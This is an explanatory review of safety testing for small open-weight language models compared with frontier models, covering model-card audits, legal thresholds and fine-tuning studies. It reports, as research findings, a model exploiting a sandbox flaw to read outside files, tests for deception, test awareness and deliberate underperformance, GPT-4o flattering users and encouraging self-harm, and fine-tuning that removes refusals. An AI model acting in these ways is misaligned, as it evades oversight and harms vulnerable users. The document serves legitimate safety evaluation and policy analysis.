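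Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the American policy research institute RAND, that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and check whether 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 follow them. Only one family fulfils all four approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfil none.

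RAND's result is the harshest of the audits, but it does not contradict the others. Chae and colleagues' 75.2% includes cards that only contain certain words, while RAND's standard concerns how developers evaluate their models. A model family could have a long card and many conventional test results and still fall short of RAND's standard.

One obstacle to safety reporting is the computing power that some tests require. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* singles out tampering tests, in which evaluators alter a model, for example by fine-tuning it, to see whether its safeguards survive. These tests take a lot of computing power, and running them on thousands of models would need shared infrastructure that does not yet exist. But fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model takes far less computing power than fine-tuning one with 200 billion, so developers of small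 models have less reason to skip these tests.

### The missing figure for small models

None of these audits gives a separate figure for small models. Chae and colleagues break their results down by developer and popularity, and Mamirov and colleagues by developer. RAND reports its result for whole model families. Reuel and colleagues give a single score to models released together, such as the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

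This is a serious gap for small models. If a developer tests only its largest model and describes the result in a card for the whole family, an audit of this kind credits the smallest model too. The audit could also understate safety reporting among small models, because some come from large companies with established safety teams and might have fuller documentation than the average open model.

Nobody appears to have measured how well safety reporting covers small models as a class, though it would not be especially hard to do. A team could list the most-downloaded text-generating models under 5 billion parameters and score each one on Reuel and colleagues' scale, giving a zero wherever the published result is for a larger model in the family. Reuel and colleagues' dataset already records model sizes, so it could be a starting point for the outside evaluations.

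### A standard safety card

Chae and colleagues propose that developers fill in a standard form, called a safety card, when they release an open-weight model. It has nine sections:

| Section | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| 0. Scope and purpose | A statement that the card describes the model at release and does not guarantee safe use |
| 1. Identity and deployment | Name, version and type of model; parameter count and training compute; access to tools; intended and discouraged uses; assumptions about deployment, such as a lack of monitoring |
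| 2. Heritage | The base model and any merging or further training; other models whose outputs or feedback shaped this one; sources of synthetic data; copyright and data licences |
| 3. Alignment | Each stage of safety training and whether the feedback came from people or AI; who tried to break the model, and how |
| 4. Observed safety behaviour | Responses to direct, reworded, role-play and multi-turn harmful requests and to jailbreaks; size of the test set, type of judge and date; checks on medical, legal, financial, self-harm and child-safety content; bias; how easily users can remove the safeguards |
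| 5. Benchmark results (optional) | Scores and comparisons, the method and judge, and whether others can reproduce the results |
| 6. Limitations and gaps | Known failures; anything the developer did not test, such as other languages or tool use |
| 7. Notice on derivatives | The limits on applying these results to altered copies, and advice for people who make them |
| 8. Related documents | Use policy, licence and technical report, and whether they agree with the card; a contact for safety concerns |

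Section 4 of the form would help app makers most. An answer like "minimal policy violations" would not be enough to complete it, because the form requires the number of test items and the type of judge. The example answer for direct harmful requests is a refusal rate of 95%.

Making benchmark results optional is harder to defend. Chae and colleagues put a model's origins first because they think nobody can fully understand its safety without knowing which other models influenced it. This information is useful, since small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones. But an app maker choosing between two small models needs to know how often each one gives a harmful answer, and a list of the models that influenced them is a poor substitute.

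Chae and colleagues respond to the objection that compulsory disclosure burdens developers and rarely helps readers. They reply that consumers may ignore model cards, but the cards are meant for people with technical skills, and that voluntary cards could prevent stricter regulation. Writing a card is also quick. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, and downloads of those models rose moderately. Testing would account for most of the expense of a safety card.

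The other objection to disclosure is that developers will report only what flatters them. Chae and colleagues accept this as a limit of any self-reported document and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform. Omissions would at least be easier to see in a form with blank fields than in a free-form card.

Safety results apply only to the exact release that the developer tested and do not automatically carry over to derivative models. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. They may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word, and they must repeat the tests in section 4 after a significant change.

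Few people who make derivative models could meet this standard today. In mid-2026, people were publishing about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, so the standard would require up to 6,000 new evaluations a month for that family alone. Chae and colleagues set a lower minimum for fine-tuned copies, which is a spot check of the most important safety scenarios. A volunteer could do this if the original developer had published its test set.

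The rule also leaves some doubt about whether quantised models, the copies that most phone users run, need a new safety evaluation. It lists distillation, model merging, added synthetic data and renewed alignment training as changes that require one, but not quantisation. The accompanying advice to test "even if modifications seem minor" would cover a 4-bit copy, but someone who thinks of quantisation as a change of file format could easily miss that the advice applies.

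## Which tests do frontier models get that small models do not?

Developers of frontier models test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users and whether it behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. They also let outside organisations test the model before release. None of the small releases compared earlier comes with published results from any of these tests. A few open-weight models have had similar testing, but the most thoroughly tested ones are far too large for a phone.

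### Two frontier models beside three small ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has about 125 pages on safety tests. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. The table compares the tests in this card with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, and those for three small models. The OpenAI entry on dangerous capabilities comes instead from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

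| Kind of test | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemma 4 E2B, MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Single requests and long conversations; child safety, suicide, eating disorders | Difficult prompts; users under 18 | Gemma 4: "minimal policy violations", no figure. Others: none reported |
| Jailbreaks | Attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards, by staff and outsiders | Fixed prompts and multi-turn attacks | None reported |
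| Dangerous capabilities | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | None reported |
| Behaviour as an agent | Malicious coding and computer use, influence campaigns, hidden instructions | Harmful tasks, ignored restrictions, hidden instructions | Skill at using tools, not safety |
| Deception | Misleading users, lying under pressure | Deception about code and about a broken search tool | None reported |
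| Awareness of being tested | Signs that the model recognises a grader; deliberate underperformance | Good behaviour put on for a test | None reported |
| Outside testing | METR and other partners | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | None reported |

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research specialises in studying deceptive behaviour. Both frontier cards also cover whether the model could hide its actions from the people or programs monitoring it, a risk the table leaves out.

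Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its system card section by section. The card keeps the same main chapters and adds sections on impossible tasks and on whether the model would publish harmful content to the public registries where programmers get code.

Frontier model cards also include unfavourable results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that it was less honest under pressure. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", mainly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Gemma 4's model card includes no test in which the model did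 worse than its predecessor.

Some frontier tests need human participants. In a trial that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card, teams worked with the model on demanding scientific tasks. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's biology report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for chemical and biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have changed it, and calls such judgements "a function of vibes".

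### What outside testing can catch

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a fault that testers found in time. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October, three weeks before its release. It tested versions with all of OpenAI's safeguards, one without the separate classifiers that screen for biological content, and one with no biological safeguards.

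The version without classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. With all safeguards on, the model had refused throughout, so users of the hosted service would probably have had some protection even if nobody had noticed the fault.

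In SecureBio's test, the version that failed was the one without classifiers. It is also the version closest to an open-weight release, because open-weight models come without that second layer.

Frontier developers also tend to test their cheaper models separately. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, from its lower-cost line, and has sections on harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, invented facts and deception. Google DeepMind, by contrast, covers all five sizes of Gemma 4 with one statement.

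### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Refusal tests measure only the version a developer releases, so in 2025 OpenAI also tested altered versions before releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

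The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to almost zero and left its general ability about the same. They then trained it further on biology with a web browser, and separately on hacking competitions with a computer terminal.

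The comparison models were OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both areas. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. A reader who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

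The altered model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had added training data for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. In four other tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

Hacking ability hardly changed. Removing refusals did not help because the model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, and most of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. All versions scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

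OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered. The scores may overstate this increase because OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models, and DeepSeek's model might also have improved with the same fine-tuning. But a real attacker might have better data or tools than OpenAI used, in which case the study's worst-case estimate would be too low.

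Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another problem with comparing a model only with its rivals. A series of developers could each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and correctly report that it had added little risk. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. They thought it possible that even small open models would reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

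gpt-oss-20b, the version more likely to run on a laptop, did not go through the worst-case test. At 4 bits each, 20 billion parameters take up about 10 GB. Wallace and colleagues chose the 120-billion-parameter model because it was more capable, and the smaller one would probably have scored lower after the same training. But they did not measure how much lower, or how easily someone could remove its refusals.

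### METR's review of the test

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. METR saw an early draft, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. It did not test gpt-oss or judge whether OpenAI should release it. Suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account.

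METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table adds up to eight, possibly because it counts one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. Some of the advice clearly improved the study. For example, METR asked for more checks on the laboratory-protocol test, and OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, so it reran all the models.

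OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. The study's reassuring result depends on o3 being below High. Outsiders can compare gpt-oss with o3, but without those thresholds they cannot check how far o3 was from the High threshold.

The imagined attacker also leaves out a situation that is quite likely with open weights. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. Each later user would start from a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested, without paying for the retraining.

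### The tests of Inkling and Inkling-Small

In July 2026 the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight models after testing them about as broadly as frontier models are tested. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, work by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities.

The internal tests covered whether the models had dangerous knowledge of chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, and whether they could use it. They also covered ordinary harmful requests and misuse of the models as agents. Another set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. These pairs show whether a model recognises harm or refuses anything containing an alarming word.

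The outside organisations divided the work by risk:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Like OpenAI, it used other open models as its main point of comparison, though it wrote that matching them was not enough. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input could make harmful abilities easier to use.

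Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) report each model's safety scores on StrongREJECT, which consists of harmful requests, and FORTRESS, which has an adversarial set and a matching harmless set. Higher scores appear to mean safer answers on StrongREJECT and the adversarial set, and fewer refusals on the harmless set.

| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
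|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| FORTRESS, adversarial | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| FORTRESS, harmless | 95.9% | 96.9% |

The two models score almost equally on plain harmful requests, but the smaller one does noticeably worse on the adversarial set. Gemma 4's single statement for all sizes could hide a difference like this. The Inkling-Small card also lists adversarial-set scores for five open-weight models from other developers, ranging from 32.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 86.3% for MiniMax M2.7.

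The cards omit scores for the versions with refusals suppressed, although those scores are the most relevant to what an attacker could do with the weights. Thinking Machines Lab says that both models still sometimes comply with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play, and it advises developers to add a guard model.

Neither Inkling nor Inkling-Small is a small language model in the sense used here. Inkling has 975 billion parameters. Inkling-Small has 276 billion, of which it uses 12 billion for each token, and even its quantised version needs at least 180 GB of memory.

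### How the law separates large and small models

Laws on AI safety testing mostly use the amount of computation in training to decide which models they cover. A common estimate for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training adjusts the parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

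6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

The table compares this with the thresholds in the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025.

| Category | Threshold | Main duties | The 2-billion-parameter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ operations, as an indication, plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, information for app makers, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | 1.8 times above |
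| EU: general-purpose model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Safety evaluation including adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 56 times below |
| California: frontier model | 10²⁶ | A public report at release; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | 556 times below |

The example model would therefore count as a general-purpose model in the EU, but its developer would not have to do adversarial testing. The developer would have to train it on about 833 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations.

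The formula can leave out some of the computation behind a small model. The EU counts the computation used to produce synthetic training data, which matters for models that learn from larger ones. Suppose a 31-billion-parameter model had processed all 15 trillion tokens to provide training signals for the small one. At two operations per parameter per token, that would add about 9.3 × 10²³ operations. The total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴, still only about one-ninth of the systemic-risk threshold.

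The EU AI Act also exempts open-source models from some requirements, but this explains little of the difference in testing. Models without systemic risk have no duty to run adversarial tests, whether they are open or closed, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It covers developers who publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They do not have to prepare technical documentation or information for app makers, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

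A developer can also have legal duties for a large model that it does not have for a small one. California's law might require Google to assess the catastrophic risks of a new Gemini model, but a model as small as Gemma 4 E2B would be far below the law's threshold.

The European Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and its number of registered users. In principle, this could cover a small model in very wide use. But people can download an open-weight model and run it offline without registering, so the Commission would lack one of the clearest signs of wide use.

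Modified copies are even less likely to come under these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider, with the responsibilities that brings, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, a third is 6 × 10²² operations, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a small model at home will use nearly that much, and quantisation normally takes far less.

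### How company policies add to the difference

The law explains only some of the differences in testing between frontier and small models. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. It also calls for outside evaluators in most cases. Anthropic says it uses such evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets the EU and Californian rules.

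Anthropic's tests of how Claude answers questions about eating disorders have more to do with its usage policy and its many users than with any threshold. The developer of a small model could run similar tests, and they would cost much less than a trial with teams of scientists. The figures for harmful content are therefore missing mostly because of developers' choices.

Company frameworks for severe risks usually classify models by what they can do, not by how much computation was used to train them. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Such a framework could cover a model small enough to run on a phone if it had dangerous abilities, even if its training compute were far below every legal threshold.

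But the developer would have to test the model to find that out, or infer from its size, reasonably or not, that testing was unnecessary. Thinking Machines Lab may well have gone beyond the legal minimum with Inkling-Small. The formula counts only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, and Inkling-Small has 12 billion. It would need about 139 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold, nearly four times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

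## Is it reasonable to test small models less?

Developers can reasonably spend less on testing whether a small model could help someone make a biological weapon, at least for now. It is much harder to justify skipping tests for bad crisis advice, false medical facts or biased decisions, because even a model with very little ability can cause those harms.

The case for lighter testing combines four claims:

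- Dangerous abilities grow with a model's size.
- Severe harm requires those abilities.
- Testing is expensive, especially for small developers.
- Effort should follow risk.

Supporters of lighter testing can add that a small model changes little when people can already download larger ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this kind of argument, calling Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", based partly on a trial with human participants. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Someone planning an attack could download one of those open-weight models and would have little reason to use one small enough to run on a phone.

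That reasoning applies only to people who choose a model for its dangerous abilities. Someone who asks a health app about a painkiller uses whatever model the app's developer chose.

### The Safety Gap study

The best evidence that danger grows with model size comes from a paper by the safety research organisation FAR.AI. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. It compared each released model with copies whose safeguards had been removed by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly.

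They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. For each question, the researchers checked which of the four answers the model rated most probable, so a refusal could not hide what it knew. They measured compliance separately, as the share of dangerous requests that a judge model counted as answered. They then multiplied the two:

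effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The "safety gap" is the difference in this score between the altered copy and the released model. The table gives the biology results, with copies altered by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples.

| Model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance after fine-tuning | Capability as released | Capability after fine-tuning |
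|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 |

After fine-tuning, the largest Llama scores about twice as high as the smallest Llama, and the largest Qwen scores more than three times as high as the smallest Qwen. This supports the claim that danger grows with size, but the score is a rough measure, since a model that guessed at random and complied with everything would get 0.25. Greater knowledge also explains only part of the growth. Between the smallest and largest Llama, accuracy rises by a factor of 1.5 and compliance after fine-tuning by a factor of 1.4.

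The released models show a different pattern. Qwen2.5 1.5B scores almost three times as high as the 72-billion-parameter model because, without any alteration, it complied with three quarters of the dangerous biology requests. Fine-tuning made the 0.5-billion-parameter model less compliant, probably because it had few safeguards to remove and the extra training damaged it. Alibaba would have missed these results if it had tested only its largest model.

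Dombrowski and colleagues point out that they studied only two model families and that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones about the same subject. The models they studied also all date from 2024, before Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

WMDP also distinguishes poorly between large models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, barely above the 2024 Llama's 85%, though the test set-ups differed. If large models have reached the test's ceiling, small models could be further behind them in ability than these scores suggest, which would strengthen the case for testing small models less.

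### Ability moves into smaller models

The strongest objection to testing small models less is that the model size needed for a given ability keeps falling. In its own results, Google DeepMind compares Gemma 4 E2B with Gemma 3 27B, which came out about a year earlier and has five times as many parameters in total.

| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5% | 20.8% |
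| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.0% | 29.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4% | 42.4% |
| MMLU Pro (questions across academic subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Tau2, retail (customer service with software tools) | 34.6% | 6.6% |
| Tau2, airline (the same for an airline) | 31.0% | 39.0% |
| Terminal Bench Hard (difficult command-line tasks) | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The comparison favours E2B because it reasoned before answering, while the older model ran without a reasoning mode. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also compares the two on long texts with neither model reasoning, and E2B scores lower on four of six results. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow links through a large network, E2B scores 4.1 and the older model 32.8. The reasoning mode probably accounts for a good part of E2B's lead in mathematics and programming, although the long-text results do not isolate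 its effect because small models may have particular trouble with long texts.

The source of the lead matters little for safety, because anyone who downloads the model can switch on its reasoning mode. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that extra computation while a model answers can change its risk without any more training. The legal thresholds for training computation therefore do not account for this change in risk.

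The Gemma result fits a broader trend. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper by a RAND researcher, analysed scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card match frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Both sources warn that developers may tune small models to benchmarks, which would mean that small models really lag further behind the frontier.

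A phone can only hold a much smaller model than a gaming card can, so phone models should lag even further behind the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 scores 42% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as E2B in April 2026. On this one test, a phone model was about 29 months behind the frontier. If that lag also held for dangerous abilities, phone models would reach today's frontier level around spring 2029.

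There is good reason to doubt that small models will catch up equally fast in every capability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes skills such as reasoning, which better training can pack into fewer parameters, from facts, which a model has to store. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found no clear increase over time in the number of obscure facts stored by models of a given size. This would explain why E2B beats the older model at mathematics but not on MMLU Pro, which depends more on knowledge. If making a weapon requires a lot of obscure knowledge, small models should stay behind at that task for longer than their mathematics scores suggest.

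But limited storage is weak protection against someone with a narrow goal. Li cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a 2-billion-parameter model could hold

2 × (2 × 10⁹) = 4 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.5 GB

That is very little for a general encyclopedia but plenty for one specialised subject. Someone could fine-tune the model on that subject, or connect it to a search tool instead of relying on its memory.

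Some hazardous knowledge also isn't obscure. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite, a newer and lighter model, scores 71% on the chemistry part of WMDP, compared with 66% for the older Nova Premier. Nova 2.0 Lite is a hosted service rather than a phone model, but the result is another reason not to exempt models from testing based on size alone. An exemption based on measured ability would stay useful for longer, because a new small model that scored high enough would no longer qualify.

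### Harms that need little ability

Severe harm plausibly requires advanced abilities in the case of biological weapons, but not in many everyday uses. A person in a suicidal crisis may need a model to disagree with them, and one agreeable answer can do serious harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. GPT-4o was a frontier model, but the fault was in how it responded to users, not in any scientific skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recounts that OpenAI then went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with a model already on people's phones.

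A model's lack of ability is itself a danger when people ask it for medical facts. If small models store fewer facts, they have more opportunities to invent one. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a health app one question a week, and one answer in 10,000 leads someone to take a dangerous dose. That would injure ten people a week, and a test of whether the model can help make biological weapons would not detect the problem.

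A model needs even less ability to be biased. One that sorts job applications can treat applicants unfairly just by rating some names slightly lower than others. It can do this without writing anything offensive, so a test of harmful requests would miss it too.

To produce harassment or misinformation, a model mainly has to write fluently and not refuse. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an overall attack success rate of 12.3% for Gemma 4, the lowest of the Gemma generations it compares. The rate was at or near zero for four types of harm but 52.8% for misinformation.

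Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open models with 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. He also simulated the computing needs of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and sexual extortion campaigns, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. The simulation is limited evidence because it measured only whether the hardware could produce enough text, images and audio, not whether the campaigns would work. Puri concedes that models under 30 billion parameters may not yet be good enough. Some of the campaigns also depend on image and voice generators, which safety tests of a language model would not cover.

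When a model acts as an agent, low ability can increase risk rather than reduce it. Gemma 4 E2B fails about two thirds of the retail tasks in Tau2 and 97% of the tasks in Terminal Bench Hard. This makes it a poor tool for a hacker, but also a risky assistant for someone who lets it reorganise their files, since it may misunderstand an instruction and delete the wrong folder. Many failures are harmless because the model simply stops. The benchmark scores don't distinguish these from damaging failures, which a developer would have to count separately.

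Supporters of lighter testing could reply, with some justification, that each of these harms is smaller than a pandemic and that app makers are better placed to test for them. But if testing effort should follow risk, it should reflect how often a harm occurs as well as how bad it is, and a very popular small model could cause a lot of moderate harm.

### How much testing costs

Some tests, such as trials with human participants or a worst-case study like the one OpenAI did on gpt-oss, are probably too expensive for most developers of small models.

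A basic test of harmful requests is in a different price range. Suppose a developer gives a 2-billion-parameter model 3,000 harmful requests and it writes 300 tokens in reply to each, or 900,000 tokens in all. At two operations per parameter per token, the answers take

2 × (2 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10⁵) = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

A judge model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ more operations to read them. The total is less than a millionth of the 1.8 × 10²³ operations estimated earlier for training the small model. The developer would also have to write or choose the requests and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. This staff time would probably cost much more than the computing, but a company that can afford to train the model can afford to test it this way.

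Some small models come from large companies, including Google, Alibaba and Microsoft. The argument that testing costs too much applies much better to a volunteer who uploads a quantised copy than to the company that trained the original.

### Proportionality in law and policy

In EU law, proportionality is a binding limit on what regulators can demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply it to AI testing. Several of them work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. A required evaluation has to meet three conditions:

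- **Suitable:** it gives useful information about the risk, which means it should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessary:** no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as effective.
- **Balanced:** its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

A human trial of whether a 2-billion-parameter model helps people make biological weapons would probably not meet the second condition if a cheap test could rule out the danger. Testing the model on 3,000 harmful requests should meet all three conditions.

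Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model the part of the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so the evaluator can stop there. If the model succeeds, the evaluator moves on to BountyBench, which is closer to real security work, or to CyberGym, which has more tasks and appears to cost the most.

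Gemma 4 E2B would probably not get past the first stage of cybersecurity testing, given its score on Terminal Bench Hard. Biology is harder because WMDP is a poor first test. Even Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 51% of the biology questions correctly, twice the rate of random guessing, so it did not clearly fail. The developer would need a harder test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test that Amazon uses, on which expert virologists average 22.1%. The evaluator also has to work around the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

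Proportionality doesn't always favour less testing. Mougan and colleagues list open availability and the number of potential users among the early signs of risk, and a small model can be openly available and have many potential users. They also argue that regulators should weigh the burden against the developer's resources, which would justify asking more of Google than of OpenBMB. But their article is about the most advanced models, and following the principle is voluntary for developers of small models below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

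Developers and researchers use "proportionate" more loosely. Google DeepMind promises "safety mitigations proportionate to potential risks" in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, but does not explain how it estimated the risks of each model size. RAND's "proportional evaluation" can require more testing for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the US government's voluntary review of AI models apparently excludes open-weight models. He mostly has large models in mind, but his argument also applies to small ones. Some people object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. A better answer is that most users never remove the safeguards, so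 tests of the released version show them what to expect, even if those tests reveal little about what a determined attacker could do.

### Tests a 2-billion-parameter model would still need

Neither side appears to have published a list of tests for a model of this size, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| Test | Lighter testing | Stricter testing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and crisis conversations | Yes, with figures | Yes, with figures for several languages and for quantised copies |
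| False medical facts and biased decisions | If the developer promotes such uses | Yes |
| Damage caused while using tools | If the developer advertises tool use | Yes |
| Cheap tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking | Yes | Yes |
| The same tests after harmful fine-tuning | Only if the first results are worrying | Yes |
| Human trials and tests for scheming | No | Only if cheaper tests find relevant abilities |

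Even the lighter list includes more than developers have published for Gemma 4 E2B, MiniCPM5-2B or Qwen3.5-2B. Google DeepMind advertises Gemma 4 for "highly capable autonomous agents", so on either view it should test whether E2B causes damage when using tools.

People who oppose restrictions on open models can accept much of this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that such restrictions may undermine safety, but the protections it lists include safety evaluations before release and new tests after someone modifies a model.

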